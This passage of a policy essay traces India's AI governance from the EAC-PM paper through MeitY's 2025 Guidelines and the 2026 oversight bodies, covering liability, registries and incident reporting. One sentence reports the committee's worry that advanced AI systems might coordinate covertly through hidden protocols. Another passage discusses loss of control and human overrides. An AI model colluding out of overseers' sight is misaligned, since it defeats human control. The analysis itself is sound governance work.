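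Matthan doubts that anyone can do this. Companies connect AI to other products through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another. Services such as Zapier let people who can't code chain several products together. He argues that it may already be impossible to hold one person or company responsible when such a chain produces a bad result.

He is probably right about blame, but the law can assign liability without settling who was at fault. SEBI faced much the same problem with software vendors, brokers and investors. It made the broker the principal and the vendor its agent, and made brokers solely responsible for handling investors' complaints about algorithmic trading. An injured investor knows whom to approach, and the broker can settle with the vendor afterwards. The law could likewise make the grid operator liable for a blackout and let it recover the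 cost from the developer if the factsheet was misleading.

This solution also has limits. AI often has no gateway like the licensed broker that handles every retail stock order. Someone who assembles a harmful chain of services at home may be unable to pay for the damage, while the large company whose model performed most of the steps avoids liability through its terms of service. "Skin in the game" is also weaker for public bodies, which run most of India's grid, because taxpayers or electricity customers would ultimately pay the fine. Sandeep G expects any Indian scheme to cover government agencies as well as private companies. Such a scheme would need non-financial penalties.

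Liability can also undermine the other half of this instrument, compulsory incident reporting, because a company that must pay for every failure has a reason to hide the ones nobody else noticed. The paper does not discuss this conflict. A regulator could reduce it by punishing concealment much more heavily than the failure itself.

Sanyal still stresses accountability more than any other part of the scheme. At a conference in New Delhi on 10 June 2026, he again called AI a non-deterministic complex system and said that what works is skin in the game, with "identifiable actors who bear the consequences of failure", as the news agency ANI reported in *India's AI Strategy* (2026). He added that AI would ultimately need a global system of governance, which he compared with the International Monetary Fund and with SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The comparison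 is loose, because neither body makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. The 2024 paper had criticised the United Nations for offering principles that nobody could enforce, but its own five instruments were all national.

### A specialist regulator and a registry

The last instrument is the specialist regulator. Besides the national registry of algorithms, the authors suggest a second registry of unforeseen events, so that the regulator could learn from them.

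Matthan supports only this instrument. He agrees that the regulator should be able to issue directions and amend rules as it goes, provided it follows principles in line with India's democratic values. He sees this as no different from the principles-based regulation he had already advocated.

The condition matters because a body that can rewrite its own rules quickly can also do so arbitrarily. The authors criticise China for regulating algorithms behind closed doors, but China also has an algorithm registry. The registry they propose would differ mainly in being open to outside scrutiny, so the paper should have explained who could consult it and how a company could appeal, but it explains neither. SEBI spent part of its four years on trading algorithms consulting the exchanges, brokers and software companies that had to apply the rules. An AI regulator that skipped this step would be faster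 but would probably make more mistakes.

A registry also needs a rule about what to register. Developers may update an AI model every few weeks, and one model can be part of thousands of products. The paper does not specify whether each version or each product would need an entry. The grid has few operators, and each could register every new version of its dispatcher before using it. Most AI is harder to find than a grid dispatcher or a trading algorithm. An exchange can spot an unregistered trading algorithm because every order reaches its computers, but an AI regulator would not know about a program running on a company's own servers until the company reported it or somebody complained.

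## What India did from 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, two months after the paper's cover date, MeitY told companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India. The advisory took effect immediately and also required steps against deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, as Mohanty and Sahu recount in their Carnegie India study. According to Pattanaik's *From Guidelines to Law* (2026), the permission rule covered "unreliable" models. Since every language model makes mistakes, a company could hardly tell whether it was exempt. Industry protested, and about two weeks later MeitY replaced the advisory with one that didn't require permission. Sanyal and his co-authors had proposed registration and audits, but not a general requirement to get permission before launch.

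### A divided government

An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the March advisory reflected another agency's influence, not MeitY's own idea. MeitY's light touch also had critics within the government. Another official who helped frame AI policy complained that the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks. Mohanty and Sahu group the EAC-PM paper with the critics and quote its call for "proactive regulatory intervention".

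The people on that side wanted more regulation, but not necessarily the same kind. Requiring permission before launch depends on judging a model in advance, which Sanyal and colleagues say nobody can do reliably.

The EAC-PM paper's proposals also had little support outside government. None of the industry representatives Mohanty and Sahu interviewed supported a separate AI law, and most of the people from civil society thought a comprehensive one was premature. The two researchers expected the Prime Minister's Office, the National Security Council Secretariat and regulators such as the central bank to shape policy, but did not list the EAC-PM.

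### The road to the Guidelines

MeitY had already started a separate process. On 9 November 2023 it set up a subcommittee to look for gaps in India's AI rules (Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha, 2025, *Comments and recommendations to the Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*). That was two days after Sanyal and Dudani's newspaper column, surely too soon for the column to have prompted it. The subcommittee worked under an advisory group chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's senior adviser on science.

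The subcommittee published its report on 6 January 2025. According to Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*, the report drew largely on principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. It recommended coordination across the whole government and a "techno-legal" approach, which builds legal requirements into the technology itself, for example by using watermarks to identify AI-generated images.

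Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, thought some of the recommendations might depart from the government's usual preference for looser regulation if carried out. The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) objected that watermarks, platform labels and fact-checking tools might not be enough to deal with bias, misuse and gaps in accountability. The same objection applies to parts of the EAC-PM paper. For example, a sealed software environment that keeps a program from reaching another system does not prevent it from rejecting the wrong loan applicants.

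The public consultation closed on 27 February 2025, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, and drew more than 2,500 submissions. In July MeitY appointed a committee to turn the report and the responses into guidelines. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, chaired the committee, whose members included Amlan Mohanty, co-author of the Carnegie India study, and Rahul Matthan, who reviewed the EAC-PM paper in Mint.

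In August 2025, a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, issued a report on AI in finance called FREE-AI (Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI). The report recommended that financial firms adopt board-approved AI policies and review them every year. It also proposed a tiered system for reporting AI failures, including biased results and decisions that nobody could explain.

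MeitY published *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), by Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, on 5 November. The committee adapted seven principles, or "sutras", from the Reserve Bank's report:

1. Trust is the foundation.
2. People first.
3. Innovation over restraint.
4. Fairness and equity.
5. Accountability.
6. Understandable by design.
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability.

The third, which probably best conveys the tone, puts responsible innovation ahead of "cautionary restraint", other things being equal. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage, because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime already covered many of the risks. The government repeated this view to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, on 19 December 2025.

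Some later accounts date the Guidelines to 2026, probably because a February 2026 summary by the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), *India AI Governance Guidelines*, described them as "releasing" at the AI Impact Summit.

### Unpredictable AI, but risk classes all the same

Ravindran's committee accepted part of the EAC-PM paper's premise. It called AI "probabilistic, generative, agentic, and adaptive", and wrote that AI systems can evolve in ways that are hard to predict fully. It worried that advanced systems might coordinate with one another through covert protocols. It also wanted rules that regulators could adjust in response to feedback. But it recommended that India develop its own framework for assessing and classifying AI risks, a method that Sanyal and colleagues did not want to rely on.

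Unlike the EU's classes, the committee's would be based on a national database of AI incidents, which would show what harm AI does in India, how often and why. This partly answers the objection that nobody can foresee AI's risks, since officials would mostly be classifying harms that had already happened.

But a new class appears only after somebody has been harmed. A legal expert quoted by Mohanty and Sahu made this point when arguing that regulation should follow risk and not harm, "because the harm has already occurred." Besides the database, the committee recommended simulations and "horizon-scanning" to anticipate problems, so it trusted foresight more than the EAC-PM paper did.

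Most of the duties in the Guidelines are voluntary. A low-risk application might need only transparency reports and a way for users to complain, while one in health or finance might need further safeguards. Existing regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors and should avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless these proved necessary. This leaves little room for another approval requirement like the one in March 2024.

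The committee came closest to the EAC-PM paper in a short passage on losing control of AI. It wanted people to be able to review or override an AI's outputs at critical decision points. It accepted that human oversight does not work for high-speed trading algorithms, and suggested circuit breakers, automated checks or limits built into the system.

### Who pays, and who reports

The committee favoured "graded" liability, in which a company's responsibility would depend on its role in the chain from developer to user, how much risk it anticipated, and how careful it had been. If a bank's chatbot gave ruinous investment advice, the bank's liability would depend partly on whether it had tested the chatbot for such advice.

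This differs from the EAC-PM paper's scheme in two ways. A court or regulator would have to weigh the bank's diligence afterwards, so the bank would know less in advance about what it might owe. Liability would also rise with the risk a company anticipated, so it would again depend on prediction. A company could plead that nobody had expected the failure, an excuse Sanyal and colleagues specifically wanted to rule out.

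The committee also noted the Reserve Bank committee's call for a "tolerant" stance towards first-time or one-off AI failures in finance, left such choices to each sector's regulator, and said the rule of law was paramount.

It is unclear whether Section 79 of the IT Act covers AI systems. The section protects intermediaries from liability for what other people post, as long as they do not start the transmission, choose who receives it or change the content. The Act defines intermediaries broadly enough to include search engines and cyber cafes. The committee thought many AI systems would not qualify, because they generate or modify content themselves, and it recommended amending the Act to settle the question.

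The committee's incident database would keep reports confidential and let companies report without the threat of penalties, so that fear of liability would not discourage them. Users' complaints would go through a separate channel. Companies would not be obliged to report incidents, except those involving cybersecurity. Since 2022, India's computer emergency response team has required organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours, a rule that also covers AI built into cloud services or critical infrastructure.

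### Binding rules and new bodies

India's first binding rules specifically on AI came in February 2026, when MeitY amended its IT Rules to require labels on deepfakes. The amended rules also set shorter deadlines for taking down harmful synthetic content, according to PIB.

Pattanaik objects that a single ministry can write such rules under a law from 2000, without a vote in Parliament, and reverse them as easily as it issues them. He gives the March 2024 advisory as his example. This is also a problem for the EAC-PM paper, because a regulator that can tighten a rule within weeks can also drop it that quickly when companies complain.

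His other complaint is that nearly all the rules apply to companies and platforms, and few to the state. In Telangana, a government computer system called Samagra Vedika confused a widow's late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Officials accepted the result without checking it, and she lost her subsidised rice. She was one of thousands dropped from the rolls who then had to prove they were poor. No law required officials to check the result. Someone in the department could presumably have overruled the computer, so the case suggests that the power to override does little good without a duty to check.

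On 13 April 2026 MeitY created two bodies that the Guidelines had recommended. Its order *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) set up the senior one, which coordinates AI policy across ministries. The drafting committee had suggested that the Principal Scientific Adviser chair the group and that regulators such as the Reserve Bank and SEBI have seats. MeitY instead made the IT minister the chair and gave the regulators no seats. The group can review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines, but the order gives it no power to fine a company or shut down a system.

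Under the order, the group must also sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". This too is classification in advance, but it is based on the country's readiness, judged by data, skills, legal frameworks and the labour market's capacity to adjust. The group could therefore defer a safe program because too many people would lose their jobs at once. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* traces the group to the government's Economic Survey as well as to the Guidelines, which may explain why the criteria include the labour market.

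The second body, set up by MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), advises the first on AI's capabilities and risks. The IT secretary chairs it. Of the other members, two are academics, including Ravindran, and three represent industry bodies.

India also has an AI Safety Institute. MeitY was still only considering it in January 2025, according to Sridhar, but it existed by that November. The drafting committee wanted the institute to test AI systems, draft standards and advise regulators, while enforcement would stay with each sector's regulator. India has thus divided much of the work that Sanyal and colleagues wanted to give to one body among at least three, none of which resembles SEBI.

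### Second thoughts about a law

By July 2026 MeitY had changed its position on legislation. The action plan in the Guidelines, for which IT secretary S. Krishnan signed a foreword, had left new laws to its long-term stage. Eight months later, according to Pattanaik, Krishnan told reporters that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation".

On 8 October Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He said it should focus on safety, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), and described deepfakes as a serious social problem. He expected industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with AI's risks and said legislation alone could not govern AI. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, reports that the paper is also meant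 to cover skills training and inclusivity.

Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, when he told a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He promised only a paper asking for views, although some headlines, such as The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026), announced a framework. On 30 October, the telecom regulator TRAI published draft AI guidelines for its sector.

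The consultation paper was not published that month. On 6 December the ministry delayed publication, citing developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). The newspaper added that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption.

Sanyal could fairly take this delay as support for his view that AI changes faster than officials can write rules for it. But the delay also shows a weakness of relying on adaptation, because MeitY cannot revise rules it has not yet issued. Under the EAC-PM paper's approach, MeitY would issue basic rules now and revise them later.

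### Resemblance or influence

Several Indian measures resemble the EAC-PM paper's proposals, but there is little evidence that the paper inspired them. The Guidelines do not mention it in their text or their 51 endnotes. The committee almost certainly knew of the paper, since Matthan had reviewed it. One endnote cites a piece Matthan wrote in January 2024, and another cites the Carnegie India study, which discusses the paper. The passage on losing control, where the resemblance is strongest, cites a report by the American think tank RAND.

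The Carnegie India study's influence is much easier to trace. Mohanty and Sahu had proposed five categories of AI risk for India: malicious use, discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risk and loss of control. The committee, which included Mohanty, listed the same five in the same order, added national security as a sixth, and cited the study.

The EAC-PM has no seat on either of the bodies created in April 2026. The orders appoint most members by post, so they do not rule out that a member also belongs to the council. Officials could also have taken the idea of circuit breakers directly from stock-market regulation, as Sanyal and colleagues did. SEBI's circular on trading algorithms came out nine months before the Guidelines. The matches below are therefore resemblances and may not reflect the paper's influence. "Voluntary only" means that officials recommend a measure without requiring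 it.

| Proposal in the EAC-PM paper | Indian policy on 6 December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | The Guidelines suggest built-in limits where people react too slowly | Voluntary only |
| Partitions between AI systems | No general requirement | Absent |
| Manual overrides | Recommended at critical decision points; SEBI requires a kill switch for trading algorithms | Partly adopted |
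| Consent of several people for high-risk actions | No general requirement | Absent |
| Factsheets and audits | The Guidelines encourage transparency reports and outside audits; compulsory deepfake labels serve viewers, not auditors | Voluntary only |
| Open core algorithms | No general requirement | Absent |
| Liability settled in advance | The Guidelines favour graded liability, but no AI law sets it | Absent |
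| Compulsory incident reports | Required for cyber incidents since 2022; otherwise voluntary | Partly adopted |
| A specialist AI regulator | A coordinating group, an expert committee and a safety institute; enforcement stays with sector regulators | Absent |
| A national registry of algorithms | Only for retail trading algorithms, through the stock exchanges | Partly adopted |
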